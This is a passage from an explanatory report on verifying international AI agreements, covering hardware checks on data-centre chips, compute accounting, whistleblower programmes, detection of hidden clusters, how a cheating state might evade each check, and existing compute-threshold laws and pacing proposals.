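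Wiping the chips' memory every few minutes would erase a 3-gigabyte part of a model long before it finished loading. With a wipe every minute, each part could be no larger than about 5 megabytes, so a 100-gigabyte model would have to be split into about 20,000 independent parts. Clymer knows of nobody who has done that with a model near the frontier. But Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of accelerators takes about 43 minutes, so at present a chip on this schedule could not serve any users.

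Better re-running could also shrink the hidden channel in the outputs to less than 0.01% of the traffic. The Oxford team estimates 0.1 hidden bits per token out of a possible 17, or about 0.6%, which is some sixty times too much.

Clymer thinks developers would need at least a year to get round any of these measures, unless AI systems were already speeding up the research. Governments could use that year to build sturdier security features into the chips. In a later note in the essay, Clymer is more optimistic and expects developers to build prototypes of some of the measures within a few months.

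An agreement could also forbid more than training. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a verifier who knows only the total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, has too little information to rule out covert development. The system of taps and re-running that Cankaya proposes could also check narrower rules, for example that a data centre runs only approved models with approved software around them, and does not run them for forbidden uses. Under such a rule, generating attempts with a half-trained model is itself a violation. Without one, the operator in the example would not need to smuggle the attempts out.

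An approved model can write text that a secret site uses to train a different model, and every re-run would still match. To detect this, the verifier would need to know where the outputs went, which is harder to establish because text leaving a building looks the same whether it is going to a customer or a training program. A limit on new weights may be easier to enforce. If only weights on an approved list can enter a pod at high speed, an operator has to bring in each new version of the model through the narrow channel meant for prompts.

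### Work that is hard to classify

Fine-tuning for customers is training, though a bank that adapts a model to its own paperwork does little to advance AI. A complete ban on training would stop this work, but an exemption would let cheaters disguise prohibited training as fine-tuning, especially since many such jobs would use LoRA, which is hard to detect. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists fine-tuning among the ways to get round rules based on training compute. It also lists distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, expanding an existing model instead of starting afresh, and inference, since a model can often do better by computing for longer before it answers.

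Small experiments pose the opposite problem, since they are clearly training but may be too small for a limit on large runs to cover. Clymer suggests that a company could improve its algorithms by training thousands of small models, one per rack, and sending only the results within the traffic cap. Clymer's example of a GPT-3-sized model on every rack every few hours is too fast, because training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would occupy Lucid Computing's 72-chip rack for nearly two weeks. Smaller models could be trained that quickly, and neither a traffic cap nor a facility-wide search for one dominant run would do much to stop them.

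Models also do a growing amount of AI research. A coding agent that designs a new training method is running inference, since its weights don't change, so a verifier that looks only for training would let it continue. Several recent proposals address this use. IFP, an American think tank, suggests setting thresholds for risky automated research and encouraging companies that cross them to move resources into serving users, new applications or safety. Another proposal is a deployment lag, which would let a company do AI research only with models at least a certain number of months old. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider a lag about as good as capping the computing used for research, or slightly worse, and would ideally do both. A cap would slow research immediately, while a lag has longer-term benefits.

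Safety research needs both training and inference, so an inference-only rule would stop part of it. Gan (2026) gives a rough idea of how much this could matter in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which uses an economic model of a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is set at 75%, moving customers' computing into safety work early on cuts it to 51%. If it is set at 25%, the same move cuts it to 14%. Cutting capability research as well lowers either result by less than one percentage point. Nobody can measure the starting probabilities, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The model also treats safety and capability research as separate budgets. Gan finds that committing to a fixed split in advance has little downside unless the safety work also advances capabilities,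 which in practice it often might.

### Sorting work by purpose

These cases have led some researchers to propose distinguishing work that makes AI more capable from everything else instead. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) sets out how a company could report its computing on that basis.

The company would log every job on its chips. Each entry would record the type of chip, the hours used and who started the job. Entries for research would also identify the code, the data and any other jobs or AI agents that the job launched. Entries for inference would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later feeds into training. The company would convert all the hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and use both AI systems and people to decide which jobs were capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the result, which the company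 might publish every two weeks.

The definition is deliberately broad, so work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The table shows how this definition differs from a test for training.

| Work | What the chips do | Does it count as capabilities work? |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in reinforcement learning for a stronger model | Inference | Yes |
| Coding agents doing AI research | Inference | Yes |
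| Generating training data | Mostly inference | Yes |
| Small experiments with new algorithms | Mostly training | Yes |
| Safety research with little effect on capabilities | Both | No |
| Answering customers | Inference | Only if the answers feed into training |

Companies don't routinely report how they divide their computing, and the proposal is meant to change that. Dean and Larsen illustrate the proposal with an invented company, shown before and after a limit on capabilities work.

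| Use of computing | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer answers that feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other answers to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

When they announced the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI) by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the plan, which they published quickly because they thought it urgent.

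The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one because it lets companies use the rest of their computing for safety and for customers, whose access spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. But they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work, since companies will relabel whatever they can. If disputes became too frequent, they would drop the exemptions for narrow safety research and narrow product development. They also treat work that uses little computing as negligible. This makes auditing easier but assumes that small experiments don't add up to much.

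Dean and Larsen acknowledge seven types of attack, most of them on the logs. They worry most about the use of chips outside the company's accounts and the labelling of capabilities work as something else, partly because staff under pressure to meet a target could do either without telling an outright lie. Executives might also deceive the auditor, and employees might deceive the executives. The proposed remedies include legal liability for false reports, perhaps by making the reports part of a company's financial disclosures, and explicit statements that the company is not using chips outside its accounts or mislabelling capabilities work.

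Each report would also describe around 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. The company would pick them at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used. If 5% of the computing outside the category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 79% of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰), though someone would still have to recognise from the description that it was mislabelled.

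Dean and Larsen conclude that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real slowdown would give companies a much stronger reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6% even then. If that means 6% of all computing, a company that reported 15% for capabilities might really be using 21%. This would still be far below the 66% in their example, so the check could be good enough to enforce a large shift in how companies use their chips, but it would not rule out a single forbidden run, since the one in Shavit's example needed only 4% of the operator's chip time. The 6% figure comes from reasoning about possible attacks, and only a trial with real companies would show whether it holds.

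The method also depends on the company's own records and on a legal system that can punish the company for falsifying them. That makes it much better suited to a government supervising its own companies than to a rival state checking them. A tap or a power meter requires less trust in the operator, but it can't show whether a coding agent is fixing a customer's website or designing the next model.

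In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every proposal short of switching the chips off needs this kind of reporting, even if its rules never mention computing. Under a deployment lag, for example, a company could otherwise run its newest model on unmonitored chips.

Another option is to limit the finished model instead of checking what the computing is for. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain level until they could understand and monitor their models better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover call this worthwhile but weaker than other options, partly because companies could game it. A model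 that never expected the letter Z would have very high perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure misses progress made after the first stage of training, including progress from reinforcement learning.

### What to build first

Larsen and Dean don't think a one-year delay would be enough, and they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. One candidate is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by six researchers, including Larsen, Dean and Lifland, in which the world puts off building superintelligence until 2040. Its verification plan would allow only inference at first and verified training later. In the first stage, operators would remove the fast network between racks, and verifiers would cap the remaining traffic, require memory wipes and re-run samples of the output on approved models.

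It makes sense to verify inference first because a verifier can check each answer on its own, unlike a training step, and the tools for checking inference are further along. A pause on training today would also be very expensive. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a pause would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Tools for verifying inference would allow the data centres to start up again.

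The plan's answer to the reinforcement-learning problem depends on how much computing stays hidden. At the optimistic end of the plan's range, only 0.1% of the world's computing might escape monitoring, compared with 5% in Clymer's example. By the same arithmetic as before, a secret site of that size could learn from only about one attempt in 3,000, which would make the trick nearly useless.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, published on 1 December, warns against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into the first stage, inference-only verification. Lui thinks this stage could support a coordinated global pause, and does not call for an immediate switch to verifying training. Lui accepts that verifying training is arguably the harder technical problem, but it would allow some training to continue within agreed limits, such as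 a maximum number of FLOP.

The disagreement is partly about what governments will sign. If they agree to halt training, it makes sense to build inference-only tools first, because those tools can enforce a halt. But a halt would also stop customers' fine-tuning and much safety research, which makes it harder to accept. The proposals for American companies are milder. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes rules for how companies divide their computing and a move to an international arrangement as early as possible. A 15% cap on capabilities work is a limit of this kind, and companies could use the 15% for training. If two rival states agreed to the same cap, neither could check the other's compliance with a tool that could only confirm the absence of training. They would need to verify training as well, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that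 even a proof of concept for their design is about three years away.

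## How would the checks work together, and how close are they to use?

Every method described so far leaves a gap. Re-running recorded work can't detect work the operator leaves out of the records, and equipment in a declared data centre can't monitor chips kept elsewhere. A cheater needs only one gap, so most proposals combine several methods.

Baker and colleagues group similar verification methods into six layers. Each layer could eventually cover all of verification, from checking declared work to finding hidden clusters.

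| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Flaws are hard to fix after manufacture, and the verifier may distrust the maker |
| Network taps | Separate devices record the data passing between chips | The strongest version needs new hardware next to each chip |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power and similar readings show how busy the chips were, and re-runs check the declared work | Imprecise |
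| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other, as they do now | Adversarial, and hard for other countries to check |

If three layers each missed a violation 30% of the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). In practice some failures would be related, because taps and sensors sit in the same building, where the same operator can tamper with both. They may also rely on the same trusted cluster to analyse their data.

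The three layers that rely on people are more separate from the other layers. They also help protect those layers, because tampering with a chip or a sensor takes accomplices. One of the 18 experts Baker and colleagues interviewed explained that a change to an existing chip's design normally goes through several rounds of approval, so many people at the manufacturer would know about it. Another estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier could plausibly identify the leading ones and give each a confidential way to report a violation.

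A violation can also escape detection if it is split between two checks. Suppose the search for hidden sites and the check on declared sites each have a threshold of 4,000 chips. An operator could then put 3,000 chips to forbidden use at a hidden site and another 3,000 at a declared one. Baker and colleagues suggest setting each check's threshold at half the overall limit.

### One cheater, several checks

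Suppose an operator has declared 100,000 chips and, with its government's help, wants to use 4,000 of them for a year to train the trillion-weight model in Shavit's example. The other 96,000 chips serve users, and the operator records that work truthfully. The verifier can re-run as much of the recorded work as it likes, or demand a cryptographic proof of every answer, and will find nothing wrong.

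The 4,000 chips would fill about 56 racks of 72 chips each, and those racks have to exchange gradients. A traffic cap would slow the run enormously, so the operator would need a connection that bypasses the limiters, which inspectors might or might not find. A meter on the building's power supply could detect the regular power swings of training, unless batteries installed to protect the grid have already smoothed them out. Measuring total energy use wouldn't rule out such a run, because even the tightest limit leaves more computing unexplained than the run needs.

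Current probes on the chips would do better, because they flag any work the operator has not declared. But they depend on honest reference recordings, which a government might be able to corrupt. Wiping the chips' memory needs no reference recordings. It would erase the half-trained model, so the operator would have to bring a saved copy back in unnoticed to continue training, but wiping alone would not expose the run.

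The run also needs people to install the extra connection and manage the training. The papers that introduced GPT-4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini list 287 and 1,254 contributors. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting the run during the year, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%.

With 20 carefully chosen people, it would be only 18%. The 1% is invented, and people who work under surveillance don't decide independently, but the example shows why a cheater would keep the team small.

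Whistleblower programmes can try to raise that 1%. Baker and colleagues propose confidentially showing employees some of what their employer has told the verifier, so that they can recognise a lie. Regular in-person meetings would make it harder to stop them from reporting it. Financial rewards may also help. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received $83 million. It is unclear how well this would work in a country that treats such a report as treason.

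AI could weaken these layers by doing more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who know about a violation. Baker and colleagues expect that some humans would still run the organisation and maintain the buildings. They also mention that developers could be required to train AIs that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheater could remove that training, but the people who removed it could also become informants.

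If the operator moved the 4,000 chips to a secret building instead, every check in the declared data centre could pass.

### Chips that nobody declared

Wasil and colleagues list ten methods for detecting secret data centres or training runs. A country can use five of them without the suspect's permission. The table shows how a cheater might respond to each.

| Method | What the verifier looks for | How a cheater might respond |
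|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Cooling equipment, deliveries of computers, heat | Build underground, or release the heat into a large body of water |
| Energy monitoring | Power use typical of a large cluster | Disguise the power use, or build at a power plant |
| Customs records | Unexplained imports of chips or parts | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
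| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff, contractors or neighbours | Keep the team small and secret |

Three more methods need the suspect's consent: inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The remaining two methods need chips modified to report their location or any unauthorised use.

Wasil and colleagues were fairly hopeful about infrared images, because a large cluster gives off heat that is hard to mask. A year later, Baker and colleagues classed satellite images as a supplement that a determined state could get round. The 4,000 chips would draw only about 4 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider even 10 megawatts too little to identify an AI data centre. A satellite might find the building but could not show what was in it.

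Hiding a data centre can create new risks for a state that cheats. Few companies have built data centres underwater, for example, so a state that wanted one might have to hire a company whose staff could reveal the project. Inspectors can also visit declared sites during construction to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear plants.

Tracking chips may work better than searching for buildings. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, using inspections and perhaps cameras and hard-to-fake identity codes. They cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Suppose a registry lists 2 million chips and a state has diverted 4,000 of them, or 0.2%. If the verifier picks chips at random and asks the owners to produce them, about 1,500 checks, a manageable number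 for a worldwide inspectorate, give a 95% chance of picking at least one diverted chip.

The registry would have to be very accurate, though. If owners had innocently lost track of 1% of their chips, 1,500 checks would turn up about 15 missing chips, and the diverted ones would add only about three. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could also trace many of the chips sold before the registry began, but a state could hide some of them. It might also make chips in a factory that it never declared.

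A more drastic option is to build chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a signed permission. A secret site would then soon become useless, unless its owner could disable the lock. But whoever signs the permissions could switch off a rival's chips in a crisis. One remedy would be to require several parties to approve any shutdown. In another version, a known set of the operator's own chips issues the permissions while the verifier watches, so the verifier learns which chips are running but can't turn them off.

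A verifier could still miss a small site. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could prevent violations of a fixed size indefinitely, because improvements in chips and algorithms mean the same forbidden training run needs fewer chips each year. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what weaker ones can do.

### What happens after an alarm

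A real violation could easily disappear among false alarms. Kimpson's monitor, which measured the current drawn by a single H200, raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour.

If staff could deal with each alarm in one minute, the data centre would need about 190 people on duty day and night. Shavit estimated that the whole world might need 232 inspectors.

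The figure of 11,400 is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. A standard 95% interval for the true rate per chip runs from one false alarm in about 350 hours to one in about 1.6 hours, or between 290 and 63,000 an hour for the whole data centre. This range also assumes that every chip behaves like the one Kimpson tested and does the same mix of work. That chip sat idle for most of the test, while chips in a commercial data centre would spend much more time serving users.

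The verifier could ignore single alarms and respond only when more than 300 chips across the data centre raised an alarm in the same minute. At Kimpson's rate, about 190 of the 100,000 chips would raise a false alarm in any given minute. If the alarms are independent, this number would usually vary by about 14 either way and would almost never reach 300. A forbidden run on 4,000 chips would raise the count to around 4,000, or to about 590 if the monitor caught only a tenth of those chips. The operator could try to keep the count down by training on different chips at different times, but chips that train one model together have to exchange results regularly, which would make this harder.

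Pooling does not help with errors that have a common cause. When the reference for Kimpson's monitor came from a single day, the monitor was less reliable on other days. Similar drift across a data centre, or a software update, could set off thousands of alarms at once. The operator could announce updates in advance, but a cheater could then schedule forbidden work for the same time.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which suggests investigating before accusing. Baker and colleagues set out a series of responses that follow this approach, in which the verifier would first ask for clarification. According to studies of arms control, permanent commissions, where experts from both sides discuss ambiguous findings, have settled many such questions early.

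If the answer is unconvincing, the verifier can examine the suspicious area more closely, for example by re-running more of its records or interviewing more of its staff. In the 4,000-chip example, the alarms would point to particular racks, so inspectors could check the cables there and wipe the memory. Wiping is slow, but more acceptable for a few racks than for the whole building.

After that, the verifier could ask for access that the agreement does not normally allow. The tests might release more detail than a pass or a fail. People might read the operator's declarations directly, starting with the operator's own employees and possibly extending to the verifier's inspectors. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those chips but could be very expensive. Other parties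 might also impose a partial penalty, so that a cheater could not profit from a long series of ambiguous incidents.

An operator could refuse to cooperate at any stage. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming that a refusal indicates a serious violation, as is the practice in nuclear non-proliferation. They also warn that an international agency may not be the first to discover a violation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and an AI agency would probably need the same help.

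Blame is harder to assign when a customer rents the chips. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. A provider would probably avoid blame if it reported its customer, but would look complicit if it kept quiet.

### How far each method has been tested

A verification method might pass through six stages: theory, simulation, a test on a single chip or machine, a prototype on a small cluster, a trial in a working data centre, and an attack by a team with the resources of a hostile state. The table shows the most advanced published test of each method covered so far.

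| Method | Most advanced test | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on traffic between pods | Monitor on two machines with four GPUs, and a separate limiter for one tray | Small-cluster prototype |
| The chips' own readings | 1,404 short jobs on up to eight GPUs | Single machine |
| Current probe | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 | Single chip |
| Power meter for a facility | Simulated data centres | Simulation |
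| Limit based on total energy | A100 cards measured one at a time | Single chip |
| Network taps | Prototype devices, and bench tests with artificial traffic | Prototype outside a cluster |
| Re-running inference | Exact repeats of real models on several types of GPU | Laboratory test |
| Memory wiping | Tests on H200 hardware | Single machine |
| Proof of inference | A model with 400 billion weights, proved on one H100 | Single chip |
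| Proof of training | Some parts tested on eight H100s | Mostly theory |
| Reports on the purpose of computing | Worked example of an invented company | Theory |

None of these tests monitored a commercial data centre while it served customers, and none had a state's specialists try to defeat the method. Several of the researchers attacked their own designs, which is useful, but people tend to overlook weaknesses in what they have built. FAR.AI's programme for a May 2026 meeting, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), still listed as an open question which benchmarks and attack exercises researchers would need to judge such systems.

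Some of the underlying technology is already in commercial use. Nvidia's chips can sign statements about their firmware, for example. The UK AI Security Institute has used similar features in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests on a model. But according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the confidential modes of current chips are typically unsuitable for large-scale inference with the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. They also offer little protection against an owner who opens up the machine.

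Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found a similar gap between commercial and hostile settings. The paper rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict how companies run finished models. Fifteen use technology that a major provider already has in production. None is adequate against an operator with the capabilities of a state. (One person assigned the ratings. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.)

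The methods look much closer to use within one country than between rival states. A government that can punish a company for false reports could start with a traffic monitor that the company runs itself. A rival state would want to help design the hardware and have its own experts try to break it before relying on it.

### Who is building the tools

A small number of organisations do most of the practical work. Amodo Design has built a traffic limiter and tested memory wiping and the hashing of network traffic. Lucid Computing is designing limits on traffic between pods. In May 2026, Amodo, Lucid and RAND were hiring researchers and engineers to develop prototypes. MIRI works on taps and re-running, an Oxford team has simulated a device for fingerprinting traffic, and Anthropic has released FlashProve, its prototype for proving inference. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*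 (Perrigo, TIME, August 2026) describes the people involved as a small group of engineers.

The field seems to be growing. About 40 people attended a workshop started by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes it as the first of its kind on verifying AI treaties. More than 100 researchers and engineers came to the AViD workshop in May 2026. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems on their list were getting little or no attention, but many of the tests in the table date from 2026.

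The grants that Baker and colleagues report are small compared with the cost of the chips. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $4.1 million for research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the proposed tamper-proof enclosures with a second processor. That would buy about 137 H100s at $30,000 each. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy announced a programme for hardware mechanisms that was expected to provide $2–10 million, though not all of it for verification. By May 2026, the AViD organisers were offering quick research grants, and the funder Coefficient Giving was running an incubator for people who might start organisations in the field.

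Companies may pay for some of the work for their own reasons. Participants at AViD gave particular attention to proving which version of a model is running, because this looks feasible with current methods and is commercially useful. Such proof would let a customer confirm that the model is the one outsiders tested, and help a developer notice if an employee had tampered with it. States could reuse this technology to verify an agreement, but companies have much less reason to pay for defences against their own governments.

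Estimates of when the tools might be ready depend on what "ready" means. The Oxford team thinks a few engineers could build a demonstration of its fingerprinting device within months, and Clymer expects prototypes of some other missing pieces in about the same time. Complete systems would take longer. On Ansari's scale, a method that needs only integration or scaling up is roughly two to three years away, and one that lacks key components is five to ten years away. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept for their training proofs would take about three years. In December 2026, David (in Somerville), who surveyed the field as a non-expert, judged that the technical tools were not ready to deploy.

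Manufacturing adds to these times. One sensor or tap for every chip would mean millions of devices, since Nvidia may have shipped 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. One device for every 72 chips would reduce the number needed for that year's H100s to about 28,000, but would give less precise readings. Baker and colleagues recommend finishing prototypes and pilot programmes, then having leading security experts or intelligence agencies attack the designs before manufacturing begins. A government that skipped the attacks to save time would risk installing thousands of devices with a flaw that its rival had already found.

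The layers could come into use at different times. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need little new technology, so an agreement could start with those and with inspections. Separate sensors and taps could follow, because engineers can add some of them to existing chips. Security features inside the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they may require replacing millions of chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether the parties can verify it. If so, governments that wait for an agreement before paying for these tools may be unable to reach one.

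## Which rules exist or are proposed, and could the tools check them?

Laws in the European Union, California and New York set thresholds for training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Developers may cross these thresholds, but doing so brings extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks. The authorities learn of a crossing mainly from the developer.

### Laws with a compute threshold

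The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The Act does not specify when a developer counts as knowing this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, lists six possible moments, from the planning of the data centre to the end of the run. It recommends counting from when the company commits its chips to the run, which is usually no more than two weeks before training starts. The developer would then have two weeks to send the notice, so it could comply without telling the Commission until the run was under way.

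The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Its AI Office prefers to start with talks, according to the Commission's explanation, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the power to demand information the foundation of enforcement. If that information is not enough, the office can evaluate the model and ask for its source code. These powers give the office documents, code and a model to test, but no measurement of what the chips in a data centre did.

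To check a reported figure, the Commission could compare two estimates. One multiplies six operations by the number of weights and the number of training tokens. For 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is just under the threshold. The other estimate starts from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods can differ by a factor of two, so the hardware estimate for this model could be as high as 1.8 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold. They would treat a discrepancy of more than ten times as evidence of a violation. The comparison needs no new technology, but it can't expose a developer who invents figures that agree with each other.

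Cloud providers record who used which chips and for how long. These records are useful evidence if the provider is independent of the developer. But some developers belong to the same company as their provider, and others could split a training run among several providers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would also need help from other governments.

The American thresholds are ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. It counts later modifications as well as the original run, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) advises companies to work out for themselves whether the law applies. New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to align it with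 California's law, according to the privacy association IAPP. One remaining difference concerns California's whistleblower provisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. These provisions matter for verification because they can give the state information that the company did not choose to report.

In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that only a few models had passed 10²⁶ operations and that DeepSeek's latest models had not. Brookings mentions a worry that developers will stay just below this threshold. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so it would also be hard to prove that a company had gone slightly over it.

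The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The order required developers to report training runs above that size. Companies also had to report any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about 100,000 H100s at full speed, and cloud providers had to identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models. With a list of large clusters, the government would have known where to look for an unreported run, which it could not learn from reports on models alone.

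Federal policy has since relied on voluntary measures. Semafor reported that an order of June 2026 led to a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the message to the companies as an invitation to press ahead and police themselves.

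### Proposals to slow development

The most ambitious proposal is a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI proposed in 2025. The United States and China would lead a group of countries in limiting both the size of training runs and dangerous kinds of AI research, while people kept access to current, safe applications. Verification is central to the treaty because the parties would not trust each other.

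Employees of the leading AI companies made a much less specific request in their letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. They warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). More than 1,200 people had signed within two days, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which also reported that no company felt able to slow down alone. The letter doesn't specify what limit the tools should enforce, and Fortune (2026) found it careful and slightly vague.

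In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which some bank supervisors already have. He describes this as the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators for companies at or near the frontier. According to the summary by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would also block the training or release of models whose capabilities had outrun their safety.

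The new element would require a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety and security work, and Amodei said the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

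The American and Chinese governments have agreed on much less. After a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). A verifier could not measure compliance with either phrase.

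### Matching rules to methods

The table covers five kinds of rule. For all of them, the verifier must also be confident that no large group of chips is missing from the operator's declaration.

| Rule | What the verifier would have to observe | Methods that could show it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new large training | Whether many chips are training one model together | Traffic caps, power meters, memory wipes, re-running samples | A tested defence against reinforcement learning split between sites |
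| A cap on operations | All the computing that went into each model | Compute accounting, re-running parts of the training, proofs of training | Rules for what counts, and a working system of proofs |
| A pause between models | When training ended, and what the new model has done since | Commitments to saved weights, taps and re-running, embedded evaluators | A definition of a new model, and a way to recognise exempt work |
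| Permitted models only | Which weights and software the chips are running | Taps and re-running, proofs of inference, control over weights entering a pod | A full account of chip time, and agreed tests for approving models |
| A share of computing for safety | The purpose of each job | Job logs with outside audits, as in Dean and Larsen's proposal, and interviews | A workable definition of safety work, and evidence that doesn't come from the company |

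The existing tools are best suited to the first and fourth rules, because a verifier can check them without knowing why the operator is running a job. The last rule depends almost entirely on the job's purpose.

### A cap on operations

If the United States and China turned one of today's thresholds into a limit that no model may exceed, the verifier would have to check the total for each declared model and rule out undeclared runs.

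The total for a declared model depends heavily on which computation is counted. Developers often train models on text that other models have written. If a model generates 100 answers and the developer keeps only the best, generating them takes about 200 operations per weight for each token kept. Training a model of the same size on that token takes another 6. The token therefore adds either 6 or about 206 operations per weight to the total, depending on whether generation is counted. Erben and colleagues would not count the generation of general-purpose data, but would count extra inference built into the training process. The chips may do the same arithmetic in both cases, so a sensor could not be relied on to tell them apart. If the cap also covered later modifications, as California's threshold does, the verifier would have to follow each model through every further round of training,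 perhaps at several companies.

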